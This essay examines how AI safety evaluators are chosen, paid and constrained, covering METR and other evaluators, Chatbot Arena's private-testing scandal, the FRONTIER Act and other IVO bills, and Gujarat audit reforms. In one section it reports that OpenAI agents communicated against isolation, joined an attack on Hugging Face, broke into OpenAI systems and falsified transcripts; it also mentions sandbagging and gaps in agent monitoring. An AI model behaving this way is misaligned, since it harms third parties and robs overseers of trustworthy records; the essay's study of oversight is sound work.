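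Epoch AI, a research organisation, does more paid work for developers. Its *Support us* page lists OpenAI as a client for developing FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and for an audit of its data in 2026. Google DeepMind hired Epoch in the same year to evaluate its AI mathematician on FrontierMath. OpenAI therefore paid for work on a test that was later used to evaluate a rival's system. This is public because Epoch publishes its client list, although the list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

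Apollo Research has a less direct financial link to developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists it among 11 recipients of more than $5 million. The Forum's members are the companies whose models Apollo tests, although a research grant is not a fee for a favourable report.

Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, so neither needs a developer's fee. They do need access to unreleased models, and experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* stressed that developers give outside auditors this access voluntarily. Developers can't withhold access to models that anyone can download. CAISI, for example, has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Buck classes that evaluation as one that doesn't rely on the company's secrets.

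### What a developer can remove from a report

METR's publication terms have changed over time and differ between projects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether AI agents inside their companies could start operating without permission. In August METR published a second major report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. The table compares the terms for both reports with some of METR's earlier agreements and with SecureBio's standard terms.

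| Assessment | What the developer controlled | What the evaluator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Some of METR's earlier evaluations | Approval of the report | Whatever the developer approved |
| METR's report on four companies | Removal of its own non-public information, and withdrawal without notice | The final report, without the companies' approval |
| METR's report on OpenAI's agents | The dates covered, and removal of any non-public information | The scope and terms, and a statement on whether important cuts remained unexplained |
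| SecureBio's own reports | A chance to point out confidential business information | Good and bad results, apart from dangerous or confidential details |

Of these terms, the right to withdraw without notice is the most useful to a developer that wants to shop between evaluators. Each company could follow METR's work and leave at any point before approving the release of its own non-public information. All four named companies stayed, but the report would not have mentioned a fifth that joined and then left.

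METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with developers affected both the silent exit option and how hard it argued against redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Readers can't check whether METR would also have cut an equally weak claim that flattered the company, though any careful editor might cut claims like these.

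METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. Buck explains that comparisons put pressure on the worst company to improve, but also give companies more to lose by sharing private information. Readers of METR's report learned much more about the general level of risk than about which company to worry about.

Secrecy before publication makes a dropped assessment even harder to notice. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when, and they refer to it by a code name. METR does this to prevent leaks, but it also means that hardly anyone would know a test had begun if the developer cancelled it halfway through.

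### Is money or access harder to get?

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In its investigation of OpenAI's agents that summer, it used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, less than 1% of that sum. METR could have paid for the computing from its donations, but it depended on OpenAI for the agents' transcripts, which no one else had.

For the best-known evaluators, then, access to models is probably a scarcer reward than money. An evaluator that loses one donor can look for another, but only OpenAI can grant access to its unreleased models.

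Money still limits what evaluators can do. Barnes said hiring was METR's main constraint because it competes for researchers with AI companies, where pay has risen steeply. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent success with donors doesn't help a new evaluator unknown to them. Such a firm may need both a developer's fee and access to its models, so it might agree to terms that METR would now refuse.

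Some organisations can risk annoying a developer. Buck writes that losing official relationships with AI companies would be "a bummer" for Redwood Research but wouldn't threaten its existence, because it doesn't depend on them much. Losing those relationships would do much more harm to a firm that only tested unreleased models.

### Can a developer replace an evaluator that reports badly?

A developer that dislikes a report from METR has few other evaluators to turn to. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. It adds that no technical standards exist for testing frontier models, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

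But the developer can rely on its own tests instead of a rival evaluator, as developers already do for two-thirds of the evaluations they cite. It could also invite the same evaluator back on narrower terms. Developers decide when and how deeply to engage assessors, and the Forum says they do so "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

For now, the main threat to a strict evaluator is that developers will commission less outside testing. A new rival would take on some of the testing that developers now do themselves, which could give the public more information. It would also give developers an alternative when they want an outside evaluator named on the system card but don't like METR's terms.

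Anthropic's behaviour suggests that an evaluator can find faults without losing access. After a METR employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents in March 2026, METR published four more assessments of Anthropic's models or risk reports by early November. However, an Anthropic employee had proposed the March exercise, and a company that sets out to find weaknesses in its own security wants the tester to succeed. Anthropic might react differently to an evaluator that called a finished model too dangerous to release.

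Restricted assessments are easier to document than dropped ones. Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR noted that it had limited information about the model and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", where sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.

No developer is publicly known to have dropped an evaluator because of a harsh report. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, given the silent exits, the code names and the contracts that require approval.

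### Twenty-seven private attempts at a leaderboard

The clearest measurements of shopping in AI come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by user votes. Users see answers from two anonymous models to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Arena calculates each model's score from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The scores matter commercially because investors consider benchmark results when deciding what to fund, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes.

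*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They counted another 16 from Meta on the Arena's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew private testing was possible.

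Singh and colleagues couldn't see how these private versions had scored, so they ran two tests. In the first, they entered the same model twice without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A developer that published only the higher score would have ranked above those four models by luck.

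In the second test they entered two versions of a larger model, both of which internal tests had marked as strong candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and developers are entitled to release their better version. But the better version's published score also includes any luck that helped it come out ahead. If chance errors have a standard deviation of about 10 points, as the margins suggest, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

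Private testing also gave developers more of the users' prompts, which are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test that closely tracks the Arena. A developer with many private entries can therefore pick the version that happened to score best and also train the next one for the test. SecureBio guards against this kind of training by keeping some of its tasks entirely private and reporting only summary scores to developers.

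Several of the study's researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating the Arena after noticing that it showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models. They had something to gain from criticising the Arena, but they disclosed this, and other developers could repeat their tests.

The Arena's operator rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that every developer was welcome to submit more models and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. But it agreed to change how it selects models to show to users. It had also tightened its rules shortly before the study came out, because Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one released publicly.

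The operator is partly right about unreleased models, since customers have little use for the score of a version that will never be released. But a customer comparing two published scores would still want to know that one developer had made 27 attempts and the other had made one. The operator could have published the number of attempts without naming any unreleased model.

A single evaluator let Meta try 27 times, so limiting the number of AI evaluators would not prevent shopping. Safety assessments that take weeks are too slow to repeat 27 times before a release, but a developer could easily run a quick automated test on every version and cite the best result.

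### When evaluators publish bad news

OpenAI probably did not welcome METR's August 2026 report. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on a message board they set up, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of the transcripts that recorded their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

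OpenAI invited METR in, but METR had also been asking for this kind of access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called for outside researchers to conduct or review such investigations. METR published its appeal on July 28, and its investigators were at OpenAI's offices by the following evening, so the two had presumably been talking already.

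The attack was therefore public before METR started work. A developer risks less by inviting an evaluator when the bad news is already public, and the invitation may help it look responsible. So the report is good evidence that METR will describe a known failure in detail, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR discovered a danger that OpenAI had told no one about.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation. It set the dates that METR could examine, and the agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report quoted more than 100. METR also couldn't test the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had shut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

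On the other hand, OpenAI gave METR more access as the work went on. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited METR's investigators back twice, and they spent six days there in total. On the second return visit, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the data.

METR wrote that, while drafting its report and negotiating redactions, it was aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It says this affected some judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse METR access in future. Another thought the report had many limits but was much better than having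 only OpenAI's account.

Evaluators have more freedom with models that are already public. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's help, and Buck classes that evaluation as the kind that makes developers easy to compare, a kind METR avoided. Developers can't avoid such tests by switching evaluators, because they don't commission them. But tests of public models come too late to influence the release decision, and they can't cover models that a company uses only internally.

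### What evaluators should report, and what they do report

*Audit Cards* proposes a checklist that would help readers judge how far to trust an evaluation. The checklist covers six topics, and on each one evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work. The paper also scores 20 evaluation reports, giving 2 points for full coverage of a topic, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none.

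| What the report should cover | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Whether anyone reviewed the work, and how to correct errors | 1.10 |
| The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Their access to the model, computing power and time | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, and who paid them | 0.15 |

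The scores fall as the topics get closer to the relationship between evaluator and developer. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero on selection and payment. Only three of the 20 reports scored above zero on this topic, and all three came from developers.

A high score shows only that a report was thorough about its context. A report could get full marks on review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. A Google paper had the highest overall average, 1.44, while another Google document averaged 0.56, so practice varied even within one company.

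Most rules and policies didn't call for the missing information either. The study examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight called for evaluators to report on the integrity of the process, and only two on access and resources. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default.

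Some evaluators have become much more open since those reports appeared. METR's August 2026 report gives the number of days on site, the value of the free credits, the limits OpenAI set and OpenAI's power to redact. SecureBio promises to state its funding, its access and whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

Even a perfect audit card might not reveal shopping. An evaluator can describe how the developer approached it and what terms they agreed, but it may not know whether the developer had already approached another evaluator. Only the developer can supply a complete list.

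## Who would choose and pay AI auditors under current laws and bills?

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set January dates for control standards, so they may have to choose auditors before the standards are ready. The agreement isn't binding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

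Several laws and bills require outside assessments or reward developers that get them. Most would still let the developer choose and pay the assessor.

### The case for competing verifiers

The independent verification organisation (IVO) comes from an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets. Governments would license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety, and AI developers would have to pay for the regulators' oversight. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version called private governance and compares it to bank supervision. According to AI Frontiers, the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

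Suppose a state decides that AI models must not give serious help to someone making a pathogen. One verifier might have biologists question the model, while another might check whether beginners do better at laboratory tasks with the model's help. A third verifier that finds a more reliable method can use it without waiting for the legislature to change the law.

*Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a briefing on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, lists the advantages supporters see in this system. Lawmakers without technical training may write clumsy rules, and rules fixed in a statute soon go out of date. Verifiers would be subject experts required to keep updating their methods. Developers that passed would earn a "gold standard" seal, and perhaps some protection from lawsuits, so safer products would sell better. The government would withdraw the licence of any verifier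 that lost its independence from the industry.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that government can't keep up with the technology and that companies can't be trusted to assess their own systems. Under the IVO model, one organisation builds the AI system, another tests it and a third sets the standard.

This separation is only partial. The government would set the goals, but according to the Minnesota briefing, verifiers would write the detailed criteria and judge developers against them. A verifier could therefore attract clients by choosing easier tests, without misreporting any results.

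The briefing predicts a "race to the top" between developers rather than between verifiers. Customers who value the seal would push developers to get one, though not necessarily from the strictest verifier.

The briefing also suggests that states recognise each other's standards and results, as they do with driving licences. This would spare developers from repeating the process in fifty states. It could also let them look for a verifier in whichever state licensed verifiers most easily, so states as well as verifiers might compete on leniency.

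### Who chooses, who pays and who approves

The next table compares three IVO bills, Connecticut's pilot scheme and a proposal for government evaluators.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer | CAISI, the federal AI testing centre |
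| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee, since revised | Developer | Developer | Commerce Department |
| California's SB 813 | Failed | Developer | Developer | State attorney general |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Developer | Developer | State consumer-protection department |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government | Government | The evaluators would work for the government |

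The sponsors of the Great American AI Act first released it as a discussion draft for comment in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cybersecurity Dive reports that independent verification organizations (IVOs) certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have audited whether these developers met the bill's transparency requirements.

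Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In November, the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, released a summary of an updated version (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. The other lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the revised bill. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

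The state schemes reward certification but don't require it. SB 813 would have shielded California developers from tort liability if they met standards set by an accredited private organisation. It failed this session, though AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the independent verification organisation (IVO) model. Connecticut can approve up to five IVOs, and their certification will help a company in court but won't shield it completely.

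These legal rewards could weaken demand for strict verifiers. If certificates from all five Connecticut IVOs help equally in court, a developer that mainly wants legal protection will have the same reason as a New York motorist to choose the most lenient one. Developers would have a reason to choose a stricter IVO if judges and juries gave its certificates more weight.

Illinois chose a requirement. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

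The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with EU law. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, with exceptions such as when a company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The code sets qualifications for evaluators but doesn't require a licence. The developer appoints the evaluator and justifies the choice to the EU's AI Office. None of the American IVO proposals clearly provides for a regulator to see the developer's reasons.

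Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own confidential draft bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to a Politico report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators that found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to report them to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

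### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of auditor

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules. It would make many developers hire a compliance auditor and the largest ones hire an IVO as well.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need one, by revenue and AI spending over three years | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending |
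| What it judges | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| How often it reports | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | Developer | Developer and government together |
| Fees | Can't depend on the results | Left to later regulations |
| Licence | Not required | Required |
| Lawsuits over a catastrophe | No special protection | Nearly complete immunity |

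A developer could pass the compliance audit by following a weak safety framework, and only the IVO would have to say that the framework was inadequate.

But the IVO's standard is vague. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two honest verifiers agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. One expects the model to speed up drug research, with benefits of $500 million. The other thinks existing models could do most of the same work, and estimates the extra benefits at $50 million. Only the first would accept the safeguards. A developer that knew the verifiers' views could choose the optimistic one without asking anyone to soften a finding. Skreta and Veldkamp's work on credit ratings suggests that this kind of shopping is most rewarding when honest experts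 disagree.

The bill's explicit ban on fees that depend on results covers only the compliance auditor, not IVOs, even though IVOs would make the more important judgement. The Commerce Department could add a ban for IVOs later, since it would have to write rules on their conflicts of interest. It would also have to make them report their funding and revenue.

#### Can the developer bury a bad report?

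An IVO would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. This is a large improvement on arrangements where the developer reads a draft and decides what to publish. Once the IVO has submitted a bad report, the developer can't keep it from the government by hiring another verifier.

A developer could still replace its IVO before the report is ready. Suppose an IVO starts work in January and mentions in April that it has found serious weaknesses. The bill's verification rules don't stop the developer from replacing the IVO in May, or require the developer to explain why. The replacement might reach a more favourable conclusion. The departing IVO could refer violations of the law to the US attorney general, and if it had already concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A serious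 but less urgent finding might never reach the government.

This problem is worse for the compliance audit because the auditor gives its report to the developer. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving it, but this rule doesn't cover a report that a dismissed auditor never finished.

#### What the public would see

The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days of receiving it from the IVO. It could redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information, but only as far as reasonably necessary, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. Federal officials and state attorneys general who had joined the scheme could ask the Commerce Department to review any redaction they thought went too far.

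The report would be fairly informative, describing the scope, period, materials and methods, any limits on the IVO's access, and any weaknesses the IVO found. *Audit Cards* found that evaluators often didn't report their access and resources, so a report that followed this rule alone would be more informative than most in that study.

If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, the IVO must send a supplemental report to the government and the developer within seven days, but the bill's duty to publish covers only the regular reports. If an IVO submitted a favourable report in February and withdrew its conclusion in April, the government would know in April, but the public might not find out until the developer published the next regular report, possibly in September. Journalists and researchers couldn't get the April report through a freedom of information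 request, because the bill exempts these documents.

Another part of the bill would make shopping harder outside the IVO system. When releasing a new model, a developer would have to publish every assessment of catastrophic risk it had conducted under its safety framework, with the results. A developer that commissioned three such assessments could no longer disclose only the most favorable one. But it might argue that an unwelcome evaluation had been informal research outside its framework, and outsiders would struggle to show otherwise.

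### Would a licence keep verifiers strict?

An AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished argues that letting developers choose and pay their verifiers is a basic flaw in the IVO model. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead.

Supporters of IVOs rely on the licence to keep verifiers from being lenient. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting competing verifiers sharpen their methods while giving the government "the power to revoke a license" when their work doesn't hold up. A lenient verifier might please one client, but it would risk losing all of them. (Fathom itself refuses donations from AI companies and other corporations, though the bills it supports would let verifiers live on developers' fees.)

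How well this works depends on the chance that the government catches a lenient verifier. Suppose a harsh report would probably cost the verifier a client worth $10 million in future profit. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | Few verifiers | Many verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harsh report loses the client | 50% | 80% |
| Average cost of a harsh report | $5 million | $8 million |
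| Future profit that the licence is worth | $40 million | $20 million |
| Chance of revocation needed to make leniency unprofitable | 12.5% | 40% |

Licensing becomes less effective as more verifiers compete, unless the government also does more checking. An unhappy client can switch verifiers more easily, and each licence is worth less because more firms share the business. The government therefore has to catch a larger share of lenient verifiers to deter leniency. Reputation or a sincere interest in safety could lower that share.

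New York licensed and inspected its emissions stations too, yet those with nearby rivals were still more lenient.

#### The grounds for losing a licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department's rules would require the department to withdraw an IVO's licence if it found that the IVO had seriously departed from its approved plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

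This last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report every weakness it finds, because a warning on record protects its licence. It may also encourage IVOs to report trivial weaknesses, much as Indian rating agencies gave more false warnings after the regulator acted against Brickwork.

The government can revoke a licence on these grounds only if it discovers the poor work. The bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. This is one of the bill's most useful safeguards, but the bill doesn't say how often the department should use it or require a different IVO to do the checking. If the developer also chose the second IVO, that IVO might hesitate to embarrass a possible client.

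Employees of the developer or the IVO might know that an assessment had been too lenient. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July text for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let anyone confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model, but a lenient assessment wouldn't count as one.

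The department would also need enough staff to supervise the IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July text for doing so little to set up the office responsible for licensing. Even a well-staffed office might hesitate to close one of only two or three verifiers, because that verifier's clients would have to find another quickly. More competition would help by making each verifier easier to replace.

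#### Immunity instead of liability

Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO carelessly approved a model that went on to destroy $20 billion worth of data, the owners couldn't sue it.

Full liability could drive evaluators out of the market, but in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory markets, liability helped far more than competition did. The FRONTIER Act would encourage competition and remove most of the liability. Its section on verification sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for IVOs, so an IVO that did poor work would mainly risk losing its licence.

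By contrast, the bill doesn't protect the compliance auditor from lawsuits. But this auditor has no licence for the government to revoke, so Fathom's reply doesn't apply to it.

The July text contains several of the safeguards that supporters rely on, including a licence that the government can revoke, reports that go straight to the government and a power to order further checks. It doesn't limit changes of verifier, explicitly ban results-based fees for IVOs or set a schedule for checking their work, although regulations could do all three. A federal watchdog would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence, but the bill doesn't require it to measure how often IVOs were right.

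The other proposals give less reason for confidence. Connecticut can choose which IVOs to approve, but initial approval doesn't show that one will stay strict once it has clients. Registration under Anthropic's draft would probably be a weaker deterrent than a licence with demanding conditions. The White House agreement is voluntary, so a company could abandon it.

Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, has praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions", Capitol Releases reports. Other groups, including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, asked for stronger rules in a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published in September 2026. They wanted audits to be mandatory and independent but didn't specify who should choose or pay the auditors.

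### Bills that raise the stakes

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues report that it also relies on IVOs. If an IVO's report could decide whether a model is released, a favourable report might be worth billions of dollars to the developer. An IVO earning a few million dollars from the assessment would then be under much more pressure to write a favourable report than if the report only appeared on a website. But the government would also have reason to examine the report closely, because it would share the blame for approving a dangerous model.

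The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Three House members published an outline of the bill on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The Act is the only one of the three leading federal bills with support from both parties, though only one Republican has backed it.

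If a government agency evaluated models, a developer couldn't replace it with a more lenient private evaluator, and the agency wouldn't lose income by reporting a danger. But government evaluators can face political pressure, and they may hope to work for the companies later. If the agency badly misjudged a model, there might also be no independent verifier with enough access to notice.

Supporters of IVOs would expect a government body to be slower and less expert. Their argument about speed is stronger against rules written into a statute than against government evaluators, who can change their tests without a new law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a separate proposal that would also build up a market of private assessors. It says that with only about five frontier developers, a government body could be faster and more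 independent. It also warns that any such system is limited by the capacity of CAISI, which would need the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

Hiring those people would take time, and they could earn much more at the companies they tested. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, developers could keep choosing their own evaluators until the second half of 2028.

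## Which rules on choosing, paying and publishing would make competition help?

Lawmakers could keep private, competing evaluators but change who chooses them, who pays them and what they publish. The best evidence that such changes work comes from western India, where researchers stopped polluting factories from choosing their own auditors.

### Auditors that the factory couldn't choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year. Factories that reported a payment said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

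Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit audits of this kind. In 240 of them the old system continued. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
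- They paid auditors from a common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

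Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, which showed how inaccurate those factories' audits were.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
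| Readings for airborne particles that really were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories assigned to them. Better incentives therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, without any need to find more honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the estimate is sensitive to a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% roughly halves it. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where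 the factory was only slightly over. Factories cleaned up where an honest report would lead to a penalty. An honest report on an AI model will likewise change little unless a regulator, customer or insurer is ready to act on it.

#### Which part did the work?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show what assignment, central payment or retesting would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without retests, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee without doing the work, or accept a bribe. If firms still chose their auditors, one known for leniency would attract clients even with retests. And if the fixed fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors would keep guessing.

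There is some evidence on two of the parts, but it is weaker than the main result because it comes from comparisons that were not randomised. Reported pollution at the assigned factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had one of their readings retested also became more accurate at factories still under the old system, perhaps because they expected checks there too.

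The package cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. It ran for only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

#### An assigning office for AI

After the 2008 financial crisis, Demos, an American policy organisation, proposed something similar for credit ratings. An independent office would assign each new security to a rating agency, and a fee on securities transactions would fund it. An AI version could collect a levy from developers. Brundage and colleagues list levies and regulator-run pools among the options, and estimate very loosely that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more. A 0.1% levy on a developer's revenue of $5 billion would raise $5 million, enough for a few such audits and some retests.

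The harder problem is that a new evaluator has to learn a developer's systems before it can test them well, and drawing a new evaluator every year would waste much of that effort. For complicated work like financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments that last longer than a year. A three-year assignment that the developer couldn't end would also prevent it from switching evaluators after an unfavorable draft report, though the developer would have to keep a weak evaluator if it drew one.

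Assigning testers would stop a developer that wants to find faults from picking the toughest one, though the developer could still hire that tester privately as well. Assignment also has to be compulsory in practice. About three in ten factories in each half of the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year, even though the penalty on paper was closure.

### Fees in advance, and every result published

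A lighter reform would still let developers choose their evaluators, but the developer would pay before the work began, whatever the result, and the evaluator would have to publish. Bolton and colleagues recommend both rules for credit ratings. Payment in advance deals with catering by removing the reward for a generous rating, and compulsory publication deals with shopping.

In 2008 the three big rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge in advance for their initial analysis of structured products. The deal didn't stop an issuer and an agency from agreeing to keep a bad rating private. In Bolton and colleagues' model, investors learn everything the agencies know when compulsory publication is added to upfront fees.

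That result is theoretical, and as Bolton and colleagues concede, it leaves out the next contract, which can still depend on this year's report. Requiring publication without changing who chooses the evaluator may even make this worse. When an Indian rule made public the ratings that companies had rejected, companies reportedly turned to more lenient agencies.

Paying agencies in advance also weakens their incentive to work hard. If nobody can observe how carefully an agency works and it has already been paid, it gains most by doing almost no work. In the model, its ratings then become no more accurate than chance, and issuers stop buying them. Bolton and colleagues therefore want someone to enforce minimum standards for rating methods.

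Compulsory publication would lead some developers to commission fewer assessments, because a second opinion is worth less to a developer that can't hide it. They might also stop asking outsiders to attack early versions, whose faults are easiest to fix. A narrower rule could cover only the version about to be released and leave earlier tests private, but a developer could use those tests to find the most lenient evaluator.

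Requiring developers to publish every evaluation might improve the questions they ask. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, an issuer that must reveal every rating prefers a simple product to a complicated one. A developer under the same rule would gain less from asking several evaluators a vague question.

#### A register of every evaluator approached

A rule that every result must be published doesn't cover assessments that end before producing one. A public register would. The developer and the evaluator would each file an entry when they signed a confidentiality agreement or when the evaluator first got access to the model, whichever came first. Each would later add whether the work finished and, if not, who ended it and why. Because both would file, an omission by one would be easy to spot. The entries could stay sealed until the model's release so that rivals didn't learn about it early.

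A register like this would cost little and wouldn't expose any trade secrets. Readers could see whether a published score was the only one or the best of five, which can be enough to correct for shopping.

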